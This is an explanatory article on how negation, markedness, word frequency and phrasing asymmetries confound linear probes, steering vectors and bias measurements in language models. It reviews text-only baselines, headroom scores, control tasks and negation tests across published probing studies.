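# How Surface Linguistic Form Confounds Interpretability Probes and Bias Measurements

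## What surface form is and how it enters a measurement

A language model predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations encode, such as whether the sentence is true or whether a request is harmful. Bias researchers study whether models, or the word statistics behind them, treat social groups differently. Both fields use tools that turn text into a score. Researchers want the score to depend on the text's meaning, but it can depend on the wording, or surface form, instead. If wording and meaning vary together in the data, the wording is a confound because it could have produced the result just as well as the property under study.

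### Four instruments

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of testing whether a translation system's first layer carries information about whether the input is English or French. Researchers collect the activation vector h for many sentences of known language, then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is positive for French and negative for English. If the score also sorts new sentences correctly, the layer carries the information. The weights w define a direction in activation space. A simple way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other, as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) does for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

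A steering vector uses a direction of this kind to change what a model writes. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) starts with a pair of prompts, one for the wanted property and one for its opposite, such as love and hate. The method subtracts the activations for hate from those for love and adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes, which should shift the output towards love.

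Embedding association tests work on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words and are learned from the words that appear near each one in a body of text. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts a psychological test of people's implicit attitudes. It compares how close two sets of words are to two sets of attribute words. In an example from *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023), flower words are near pleasant words and insect words are near unpleasant ones. In tests for social bias, as in *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), lists of male and female words replace the flower and insect words.

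A bias benchmark built from counterfactual pairs compares a model's answers to two texts that are meant to differ in only one attribute. For example, a test might change "male" to "female" in the notes on an emergency department patient, leave the symptoms the same, and check whether the model rates the case as less urgent. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of this kind of triage, swaps the patient's gender and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies. If the rating changes, the difference is usually attributed to gender.

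### Four properties of form

Negation is the simplest surface property that can distort probe results and bias measurements. "Seven is odd" and "Seven is not even" state the same fact but differ in polarity, since the first is affirmative and the second is negative.

Markedness is an asymmetry in which people usually leave a default unstated but state departures from it. Linguists first used the idea for speech sounds and later extended it to words, as in "lion" and "lioness", where the shorter word can cover both sexes. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) apply it to social groups in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, noting that English-language texts tend to use "CEO" for a man but "female CEO" for a woman, and "president" for a White president but "Black president" for a Black one. Models learn this pattern. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language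 Inference* (2021) reports that a model given "A person prepared a meal" leans towards treating "He prepared a meal" as implied, but not "She prepared a meal", although neither follows from the original sentence.

Word frequency is how often a word occurs in the text that a model or embedding learned from. "The doctor examined the child" and "The physician examined the child" mean nearly the same thing, but "physician" is a rarer word than "doctor". *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words tend to score as male and rarer words score on average as female, although rarity has no obvious connection to gender.

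Phrasing asymmetry covers the remaining ways one class of texts can look different from another. Texts in one class may be longer, share a template ("A ___ cartoonist is a person who draws cartoons"), or have a different format, such as four answer options when the other class has two. They may also contain trigger words, which suggest a label that the text's meaning does not support. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" contains "kill" but is a harmless question.

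### Why wording comes to predict the label

Wording can confound a measurement when it is related to the labels, as it usually is. In constructed datasets, this relation often comes from the people who wrote the sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) examined SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. Crowd workers had read a sentence and written three more: one that must be true given the original, one that might be true, and one that cannot be true. The workers took shortcuts, such as contradicting a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Words like "nobody" and "no" became strong signs of contradiction. Length was also related to the label, since the "might be true" sentences had a median of 9 words, while 60% of the "must be true" ones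 had 7 or fewer. The instructions may have caused some of these patterns. Their sample answer for "must be true" was "There are animals outdoors", and "outdoors" and "animal" were both among the five words most typical of that label. A simple classifier that saw only the new sentence, not the original, got 67% of the labels right, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. Later work shows similar patterns. In the inference data that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analyses, every sentence containing "nobody is" has the contradiction label.

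Surface form can also enter a measurement when each class comes from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems from three separate benchmarks, which they describe as standard practice. Every abductive item had two answer options, while the others had four. The benchmarks also differed in vocabulary and subject matter. A probe on the activations of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, told the three kinds of reasoning apart with 100% accuracy. A probe for the benchmark's name necessarily scored 100% too, because both sets of labels divided the problems into the same three groups.

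Naturally occurring text has its own regularities. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a good review. If writers seldom mention that someone is White, a template that generates "White cartoonist" and "Black cartoonist" makes the first phrase unusual in a way that the second is not, so the two differ in markedness as well as race.

Steering vectors pick up surface form from the prompt pairs used to compute them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs that share a multiple-choice prompt and differ only in the answer token at the end, so the difference between their activations reflects the token as well as the behaviour it stands for. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of diverse pairs to reduce noise. Averaging cancels incidental differences that vary from pair to pair,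 but it doesn't remove wording differences that are consistent across all pairs.

### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical dataset holds 100 true and 100 false statements, and "not" occurs in 90 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones. A detector that labels a statement false if it contains "not", and true otherwise, classifies 90 false and 90 true statements correctly, which is 90% accuracy.

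| Dataset (invented) | True statements with "not" | False statements with "not" | Score of the "not" detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Balanced | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Reversed | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10% |

When "not" is equally common on both sides, the detector is at chance. It would also score 50% if "not" appeared in 20 of each instead of half, because accuracy depends only on the difference between the two shares. In the reversed set, the detector scores far below chance. When a probe does this on new data, it suggests a cue that has changed sides more than a lack of signal.

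If a probe scores 90% on the original set, it might be tracking truth with some mistakes, or it might be tracking the word "not" perfectly. We can't tell which from the original data.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined why BERT, then a leading language model, reached 77% on a test of argument comprehension, three points below untrained people. Each item gave a claim and a reason for it, and the task was to pick which of two further statements connected them. In 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contained "not", and picking that statement was right 61% of the time. The data also contained other cues of this kind. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each statement was right once and wrong once. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average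 to 50%.

### When sensitivity to form is an error

A truth probe that ignored "not" would be useless, because "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two kinds of feature that researchers had grouped together as "spurious". Some are irrelevant, such as a film director's name in a review, which can be replaced without changing the verdict on the film. Others are necessary but not sufficient. Without the "not", "The differential will not grow" would no longer contradict a statement that the differential compounds over time, but plenty of sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing. Even an ideal reader relies on a necessary feature, in combination with the rest of the sentence, and Joshi and colleagues found that removing such features from a model's internal representation significantly hurt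 its performance.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar for reviews to show that correlations alone cannot sort features into these kinds. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive labels, but changing "pizza" to "movie" preserves the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. Conversely, if negated and plain verbs are equally common in positive and negative reviews, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, yet changing either one flips it. Similarly, "not" in the balanced row of the table above no longer predicts the label but still matters. Eisenstein concludes that identifying which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the language and the task, and this requirement seems hard to avoid.

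A score is in error if it changes when the form changes but the meaning doesn't, or if it stays the same when the meaning changes but the form hardly does. Sensitivity to form is not an error in itself. Varying the form while holding the meaning fixed tests for the first error, and varying the meaning while keeping the form as similar as possible tests for the second. Four sentences about the number seven are enough to run both tests.

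| Sentence | Fact | What a "not" detector returns |
|---|---|---|
| Seven is odd. | true | true |
| Seven is not even. | true | false |
| Seven is even. | false | true |
| Seven is not odd. | false | false |

The detector's answer wrongly flips when "Seven is odd" is reworded as "Seven is not even", which means the same thing. It fails to flip when a single word changes the meaning, as in "Seven is even". A set of sentences like this, with every combination of truth and polarity, is called a crossed design.

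Both tests are necessary, because an instrument that returned the same number for every input would pass the test of varied form, and one that reacted to every edit would pass the test of varied meaning. A bias benchmark of counterfactual pairs runs only the test of varied meaning. It changes the patient's gender with as little rewording as possible, but doesn't measure how far the answer would have moved under an edit that left the gender alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make the general objection in *Compared to What?* that an attribute can only enter a prompt as words, so every edit to the attribute also changes the wording. For example, a variant in *EQUITRIAGE* changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", which changes both the gender and how well the name fits it. Yang and colleagues add that a model's sensitivity to an attribute, even when real, is not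 automatically inappropriate, since demographic facts sometimes bear on a decision.

A test can't hold form completely fixed while varying meaning, because something in the text has to change. The apparent size of the confound therefore depends on how the test is built. Joshi and colleagues tested a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs that share most of their words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The model got 56% right on HANS, a test set built for this purpose, and 94% on similar pairs from its ordinary evaluation data. HANS uses constructions, such as passives, that are rare in the ordinary data, so the low score reflects unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on shared words.

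### What it means for a finding to survive

A finding survives a control if its effect stays clearly above what surface form alone produces. If the invented probe that scored 90% still scores 88% on the balanced set, where "not" alone gives only 50%, it survives the control for "not". At 65% one would say it partly survives, and at 51% that it can't be separated from wording. The probe's score has to be compared with the score from wording alone on the same set. On the original set, wording alone gave 90%, so the probe's 90% there showed nothing beyond wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) states the principle in terms of a floor, the score that a declared set of simple inputs already reaches: a probe at or below the floor does not by itself establish that the activations contain anything more. A probe that survives the control for "not" can still depend on sentence length, because a control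 tests only the property it varies.

Failing a control shows that the evidence was insufficient, not that the concept is absent from the model. Yetman points out that a probe is usually much simpler than the network it examines, so its failure is poor evidence that the information is missing. The network may be able to use information that the probe cannot extract. Yetman also argues that a probe that detects a correlate of truth has still found something, because activations that track the correlate carry information about truth. That seems right, but only where the correlation holds. In the reversed row of the invented table, the same information is misleading.

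A failed control can easily be mistaken for evidence that a model doesn't encode a property, as the reasoning probes show. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove benchmark identity, number of options and response length from the activations, and accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%. They concluded that the separation was entirely due to format. But benchmark and reasoning type coincided for every item, so removing one removed the other. After the regression, all three classes have nearly the same average activation, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to separate. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to about chance even if Qwen3-14B did encode the type of reasoning. Their steering experiment provides some separate evidence against a functional role for the directions between classes, which did no better than random ones (p = 0.286). Settling what the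 probe had found would require deductive, inductive and abductive problems with the same format and subjects.

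## Measuring how much the wording alone predicts

The easiest check on a probe requires no access to the model. Researchers train a classifier that uses only the words, on the same texts and labels as the probe, and compare its score with the probe's. The classifier's score is the text-only floor, which the probe has to exceed.

### Building the floor

The usual features are n-grams, which are runs of adjacent words or characters. "Seven is not even" contains the word pairs "seven is", "is not" and "not even", and the character sequence "eve" twice. Counting n-grams turns each text into a list of numbers. TF-IDF weighting then raises the counts of n-grams that are rare in the dataset and lowers the counts of those that most texts share. A logistic regression learns one weight per n-gram, much as a linear probe learns one weight per activation.

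*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) builds a baseline from the wording of the questions. It counts single words and adjacent pairs, drops those that occur in only one question or in more than 95% of them, and fits a logistic regression to the counts. A second baseline adds labels that people had assigned to the questions, such as their category. The study subtracts the strongest baseline's score from the probe's best score and treats only the difference as evidence about the model's internals.

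A few details decide whether the comparison is fair:

1. The floor needs the probe's own division into training and test data. If the probe's test set holds out whole groups, such as every work by one artist, the floor's test set must hold out the same groups.
2. Both need the same number of training labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random toxic text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.
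3. It is worth trying several feature sets and classifiers, choosing among them on part of the training data and scoring the winner once on the test data. The same rule applies to the probe's layer, since picking the best of 40 layers on the test data would inflate the probe's score.
4. The difference between probe and floor needs a confidence interval. If the texts come in groups, the resampling should draw whole groups.

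A probe's margin can depend heavily on the baseline it is compared with. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to tell ten emotions apart. The best probe got 63.6% right, which is more than 50 points above both guessing (10%) and a probe trained on shuffled labels (10.6%), but only nine points above TF-IDF on the same texts (54.6%).

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A nine-point gain means more when only ten points are available than when forty-five are, so Garg places each probe score on a scale between a floor and a ceiling. The method requires choosing the target T that the probe predicts, the full input I that the model received, and a restricted description O of that input, such as its n-gram counts. The floor is the best score that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best score possible from I.

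For a numerical target such as latitude, the score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here E[Var(T | O)] is the variance that remains in T, on average, for someone who knows O. The gap between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

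U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 for a probe at the floor, 1 at the ceiling, and negative below the floor. For categorical targets, accuracy replaces R².

One probe was trained to separate true from false statements using comparisons of two numbers. On statements about the English meanings of Spanish words, it was right 97% of the time. An n-gram classifier trained on the same data was right 49% of the time, which is about chance. With a ceiling of 1, U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. Word patterns in the number statements can therefore explain almost none of the probe's success on translations.

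The second case comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Othello-GPT is a small model trained to predict legal moves from lists of moves. A linear probe on its activations classified squares as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.74, well above the 0.46 achieved by always guessing the most common state. But a predictor based only on which player placed a disc on each square, with no account of later flips, reaches 0.80. So U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, and the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips.

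Probes with very different raw scores can have nearly the same U. Garg also probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a statistic that depends partly on sequencing depth, which is how thoroughly a laboratory sequenced each cell. The probe's R² was 0.81 in one dataset and 0.57 in another. Sequencing depth alone gave 0.60 in the first and 0.13 in the second, and U was 0.57 in the first and 0.52 in the second.

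Headroom can shrink because the simple description already predicts the target well, which raises the floor, or because the input contains little information about the target, which lowers the ceiling. Garg shows the second case with small transformers that had learned to pool the results of simulated scientific studies. When the studies became noisier, the ceiling on R² for the total precision of the evidence fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. U changed little, from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, but the model was recovering about the same share of what was left. Taken alone, the drop in the probe's R² would have looked like a worse representation.

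### Four published probing studies, re-analysed

Garg computed floors for four well-known studies, using their released inputs and labels.

In the first, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes to predict a named place's location from the activations of Llama-2, an open-weight model. Garg's floor used only the spelling of the name, as sequences of two to four characters. For places around the world, spelling alone reached a surprisingly high R² of 0.61. The published probes reached 0.88 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 on the 70-billion-parameter model, so they recovered 70% and 77% of the headroom above the floor. The claim holds up for places worldwide and in the United States.

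For New York City, neither probe clearly beat spelling. Spelling scored 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37, while the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark had noted that the largest model did best on New York, and suggested that larger models may form a map of the city. Larger models would produce the same pattern if they made better use of borough names and street numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test supports this second explanation, since probes generalised to boroughs left out of training only slightly better than chance.

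In the same study, probes for the release dates of films, songs and books scored 0.79 and 0.89, clearly above the spelling-only baseline of 0.16. For the dates of news headlines, the baseline was 0.45 and the smaller model's probe scored 0.56. That is only about a fifth of the way from the baseline to a perfect score, so the headline result partly holds up.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction. Within most of their datasets, a classifier that uses only n-grams predicts truth at close to chance, so n-grams aren't a serious alternative explanation. The exceptions are the two sets of number comparisons, where the classifier scores 0.99 and 0.97. Without doing any arithmetic, it can learn that statements containing "larger" tend to be true if they begin with "ninety" and false if they contain "than ninety". A high probe score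 within either set is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found a representation of truth.

Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because cues from one set of sentences rarely carry over to another. The transfer from number comparisons to translations has a U of 0.94. Probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations, where the floor was 0.50.

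Two other transfers look worse. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, for a floor of 0.00. "Ninety is larger than fifty" is true and "Ninety is smaller than fifty" is false, so each cue the classifier learned predicts the wrong answer. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.07, and the one on the 70-billion model scored 0.55. Probes trained on plain statements about cities and tested on negated ones scored 0.75 and 0.37, against a floor of 0.35. Garg reports no U for these two transfers, because a floor well below chance makes the scale meaningless. Probes trained on one narrow kind of statement can evidently learn a cue that reverses in another kind.

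In the third study, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. Their data were conversations in which language models played users with given attributes. N-grams alone predicted the attributes with accuracies between 0.92 and 0.98. The published probes that read the attributes after a question about the user scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and all four scores fell within the 95% interval for the n-grams. A second set of probes, which they used for steering, scored lower than the n-grams on every attribute.

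The user's turns alone gave nearly the same floor, so the cues are in what the simulated user writes. Some of these cues reflect which model wrote the conversation rather than the user's attribute. When a classifier trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 was tested on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, its score fell to 0.76 for gender, 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

For Othello, the result depends on how the squares are labelled. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe gave the U of −0.30 above, although a nonlinear probe reached 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reaches 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. A linear probe can therefore read the effect of flips from the activations, but only with the second set of labels.

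| What the probe predicts | Text-only or simple floor | Probe | U | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 | survives |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 | not separable from wording |
| Headline dates | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 | partly survives |
| Truth, numbers to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 | survives |
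| Truth, "larger than" to "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.55 | none | does not transfer |
| User attributes, role-played chats | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | unstable | not separable from wording |
| Othello, black/white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | not separable from disc placement |
| Othello, mine/theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | survives |

Where the table gives two scores, the first is for the smaller model.

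### What a floor can and cannot settle

An n-gram list made from a whole text contains, in principle, nearly everything in the text, so the limit on the floor is how much a simple classifier can learn from the probe's own training data. If "Ouagadougou" isn't in that data, a spelling classifier must classify it by its letters alone, whereas Llama-2 was trained on text about the city. The headroom therefore includes any information the model adds from its training or computes from the input, along with surface cues too subtle for n-grams, such as sentence templates. Because of those missed cues, the floor is always a lower bound on how much the wording can predict.

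Researchers can set a stricter baseline by adding stronger predictors. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the kind of capability a query requires, and tested the probes on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes got 79% right, while predictors using single words, n-grams or E5 sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate language model) each got about 62%. The embeddings are a demanding comparison because they capture some meaning as well as wording, so a probe that only matched them could still be detecting meaning.

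Whether a probe seems to succeed sometimes depends on the choice of floor. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe that predicted whether a model was sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems beat TF-IDF by 0.11 AUROC. But a predictor based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, reached 0.727, and the probe's lead of 0.033 over it had a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The probe may therefore have found general uncertainty rather than anything specific to shortcuts. This doesn't show that it detects wording, because entropy isn't a surface property of the text. A floor should contain whatever rival explanation the researcher needs to exclude, and Garg recommends stating it before looking at the probe's scores. When no single floor is the obvious choice, researchers can compare several that use increasing amounts of information to see how much the choice matters. For black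 and white Othello squares, the floor rose from 0.62 with only the move number and the square's position to 0.66 with the last four moves and 0.80 with all disc placements.

The probe and the predictor used to set the floor should also be equally flexible. The Othello floor of 0.80 came from a nonlinear method, while the probe was linear. When both are linear, the floor is 0.76 and U is −0.07 instead of −0.30. The probe still doesn't outperform disc placement, but most of the apparent deficit disappears.

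An overall average can also hide cases where a probe does worse than a text-only classifier. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for the operation that a model performs at each step of its written reasoning. The probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models, but the text-only classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because models introduce such steps with stock phrases. The margin can also change with the test data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes for harmful requests led a text-only classifier by 0.15–0.20 AUROC on one set of prompts and by 0.03–0.20 on another.

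A high wording-only floor leaves open whether the model represents the property. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF on the responses of Gemma-3-12B-IT came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of a probe for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The probe may have detected sycophantic phrases, or it may have detected sycophancy itself, which always came with those phrases in these responses. The role-played users present the same problem. Their conversations were written to reveal each attribute, so the scores would be the same whether or not the model represented its user. Separating the two explanations requires new data in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

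U is also only approximate for language models. Nobody can measure how well an ideal reader would predict a place's coordinates from its name, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the smaller model's U would rise from about 0.70 to (0.88 − 0.61) / (0.95 − 0.61) = 0.79. A better spelling classifier would raise the floor and lower U. These errors matter little when the gap between floor and ceiling is large, but U becomes erratic when the gap is small. For education, one of the user attributes, a probe at 0.93 against a floor of 0.97 has a U of −1.17, even though the two scores differ by only four points. In such cases the raw scores are the better guide.

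### Older controls

Text-only floors address a problem that researchers had already tackled in other ways. In the late 2010s, their main worry was that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing for this with a control task. If the real task is to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech, the control task uses the same words and tags but gives each distinct word a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tag 17. No model can have learned these pairings in advance, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

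Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their ranking. Hewitt's essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes* describes tests on ELMo, an early language model with two main layers. Probes on the first layer were 0.6 points more accurate at parts of speech than probes on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. They may have been more accurate simply because the first layer makes words easier to identify, and a word's identity strongly predicts its part of speech. A probe on a random baseline scored 97.1%, compared with 97.0% for ELMo's second layer, but the second layer was 10.8 points more selective. Hewitt takes this as a sign that the second layer does encode parts of speech.

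Control tasks test whether a probe can succeed by memorising arbitrary labels for words, so they can miss a probe that relies on a surface cue in the data. If most false statements in a dataset contain "not", a linear probe can fail to learn the random labels in a control task and still tell true statements from false ones only by detecting "not".

The logic of control tasks has also drawn criticism. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that a lookup table solves a control task with no learned parameters by returning the tag the word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when random weights replace the trained ones. Selectivity therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. As an alternative,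 Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed scoring a probe on its complexity and accuracy together. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, designed new control tasks that substitute random words and match random labels. These tasks address a different bias, in which a syntactic probe benefits from the model's memory of words that often occur together.

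Conditional probing, introduced by Hewitt and colleagues in 2021, measures what a layer adds to a simpler representation, such as the model's word embeddings. Researchers train one probe on the simple representation and another on the simple representation joined with the layer, then compare their performance. A gain rules out the possibility that the layer only passes on what the simple representation already had. Unlike a direct comparison with a baseline, this method doesn't lower a layer's score for discarding information. Garg applied it to Othello, with disc placement as the simple representation. Adding the activations changed accuracy on black and white squares from 0.768 to 0.767, so a linear probe gained nothing from them. With the "mine" and "theirs" labels, the gain was 0.18.

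### Untrained encoders and the edge-probing re-test

Another control keeps the model's architecture but replaces its learned weights with random ones. If a probe does as well on this untrained encoder as on the trained one, its success doesn't depend on what the model learned. Probes on untrained encoders often did surprisingly well, and some researchers concluded that the scores reflected the probes' own ability to learn the task.

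Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of the problem to the data. In edge probing, a classifier receives the vectors for one or two words or phrases and predicts a grammatical or semantic label without seeing the rest of the sentence. They examined 17 datasets for ten tasks and found that many test items also appeared in the training data, always with the same label. In the Penn Treebank part-of-speech dataset, 97% of the test items did. A classifier could label these items correctly by recognising the word, even using vectors from a random network, because such a network still gives different words different vectors.

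Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the items that such a lookup could solve, and compared two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with randomised copies. On one dataset for recognising names of people, places and organisations, linear probes on BERT and its random copy scored 88% and 54% after the filtering. The reported drops imply earlier scores of about 97% and 83%, so the gap grew from 14 points to 34. On part-of-speech tags from English web text, the filtered scores were 80% and 26%. The trained models had encoded information that the random copies lacked, and repeated items had partly hidden this difference.

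Not every dataset followed the pattern. On a difficult test of what pronouns refer to, linear probes on both BERT and its random copy stayed near 50%. When the task was to predict whether two words in a Penn Treebank sentence are grammatically linked, the gap between the two models was only about one point with a linear probe, but nearly seven with a more flexible one. Filtering leaves only words that were new or had several labels in the training data. These are harder than average, so scores on them don't estimate ordinary performance, but they are the right items for testing whether training BERT added anything.

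### Removing a known confound from the probe

When researchers know which property might be confounding a probe, they can subtract it. Li and Kim do this in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be odd in other ways, so a probe for grammaticality might detect implausibility or falsehood. Probes trained on grammaticality did succeed on 11% of datasets about other properties, such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of datasets about grammar.

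Let θ be the grammaticality direction, again a difference between two class averages. Li and Kim compute a second direction φ in the same way for a confound, such as plausible minus implausible. They then remove from θ the part that points along φ:

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ

If θ were (3, 4) and φ were (1, 0), θ′ would be (0, 4). Since φ is the difference between two averages, a probe that uses θ′ gives the plausible and implausible sentences used to compute φ the same average score.

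Across 25 models, the probes worked about as well after this subtraction as before, whether φ was the average direction of all 26 confound datasets or came from the dataset whose direction most resembled θ. An unchanged score could also mean that the subtraction is too weak to remove anything, so Li and Kim ran a control in which they subtracted the average of 26 directions from other grammar datasets. The probes then stopped distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, which shows that the method can remove a shared signal when there is one.

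Language models assign higher probability to grammatical sentences on average, so a probe trained to detect grammaticality might detect probability instead. As a related control, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average performance fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

These results are stronger than those of Sahoo and colleagues, whose regression removed task format and reasoning type together because the two coincided in every item. Li and Kim took each confound direction from separate sentences that were not about grammar, so θ and φ could differ. Their finding holds after subtraction, but the signal is modest, with accuracy averaging about 67% on English in the five strongest models. Subtraction can also remove only confounds that researchers have thought to measure.

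### Decodable does not mean used

A probe that beats every baseline shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model relies on it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 models, and checked whether models with better probe scores were also better at grammar. They measured grammar by how often a model gave the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability than the incorrect one. Over the full benchmark, none of the three kinds of syntax probe significantly predicted this measure. Even when a probe found the link that a pair depended on, such as the one between subject and verb, its success matched the model's in only 40% to 60% of cases. The models differed little in overall accuracy, which makes any correlation hard to detect, but that doesn't explain the pair-by-pair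 result.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six open-weight models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, and so did word n-grams, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts in reverse. To find out where the information was lost, Laubrock exchanged activations between versions of the same model and looked at how the answers changed. An intervention of this kind is needed to show that a model uses what a probe has found.

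## Testing truth probes on negated statements

Inserting "not" into a simple statement reverses its truth and changes little else, which makes negation a convenient test for truth probes. A probe that detects truth should give a lower score when "Paris is in France" becomes "Paris is not in France", and a higher score when "Paris is in Spain" becomes "Paris is not in Spain". Results from early language models gave reason to doubt that any probe could do this. Ettinger showed in 2020 that BERT disregarded negation when filling in a missing word, as Tan and Blanco note in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026).

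### The procedure

1. Collect affirmative statements of known truth, ideally from one template, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India".
2. Make a negated copy of each by inserting "not", and switch its label.
3. Train the probe on the affirmative statements only.
4. Score the negated copies, and check whether the true ones get higher scores than the false ones.

High accuracy on the negated copies means that the probe's direction separates true from false statements with or without "not". Accuracy near chance means that the direction is unrelated to truth in negated statements. Accuracy far below chance means that the direction represents a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The copies contain the same facts as the training statements, so missing knowledge can't explain a failure.

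Accuracy can understate how well a probe separates true negated statements from false ones. The word "not" may shift every activation in the same direction, putting all the negated statements on one side of the probe's threshold. Accuracy is then 50% even if every true statement scores above every false one. Subtracting the average activation of the negated set before scoring avoids this problem, as does using AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

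### Probes that failed on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran the test on Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They rebuilt the probes for three late layers of LLaMA 30b, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained them on several topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on a topic left out of training.

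| Test statements | Trained on affirmatives only | After adding some negations |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | |
| Companies, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

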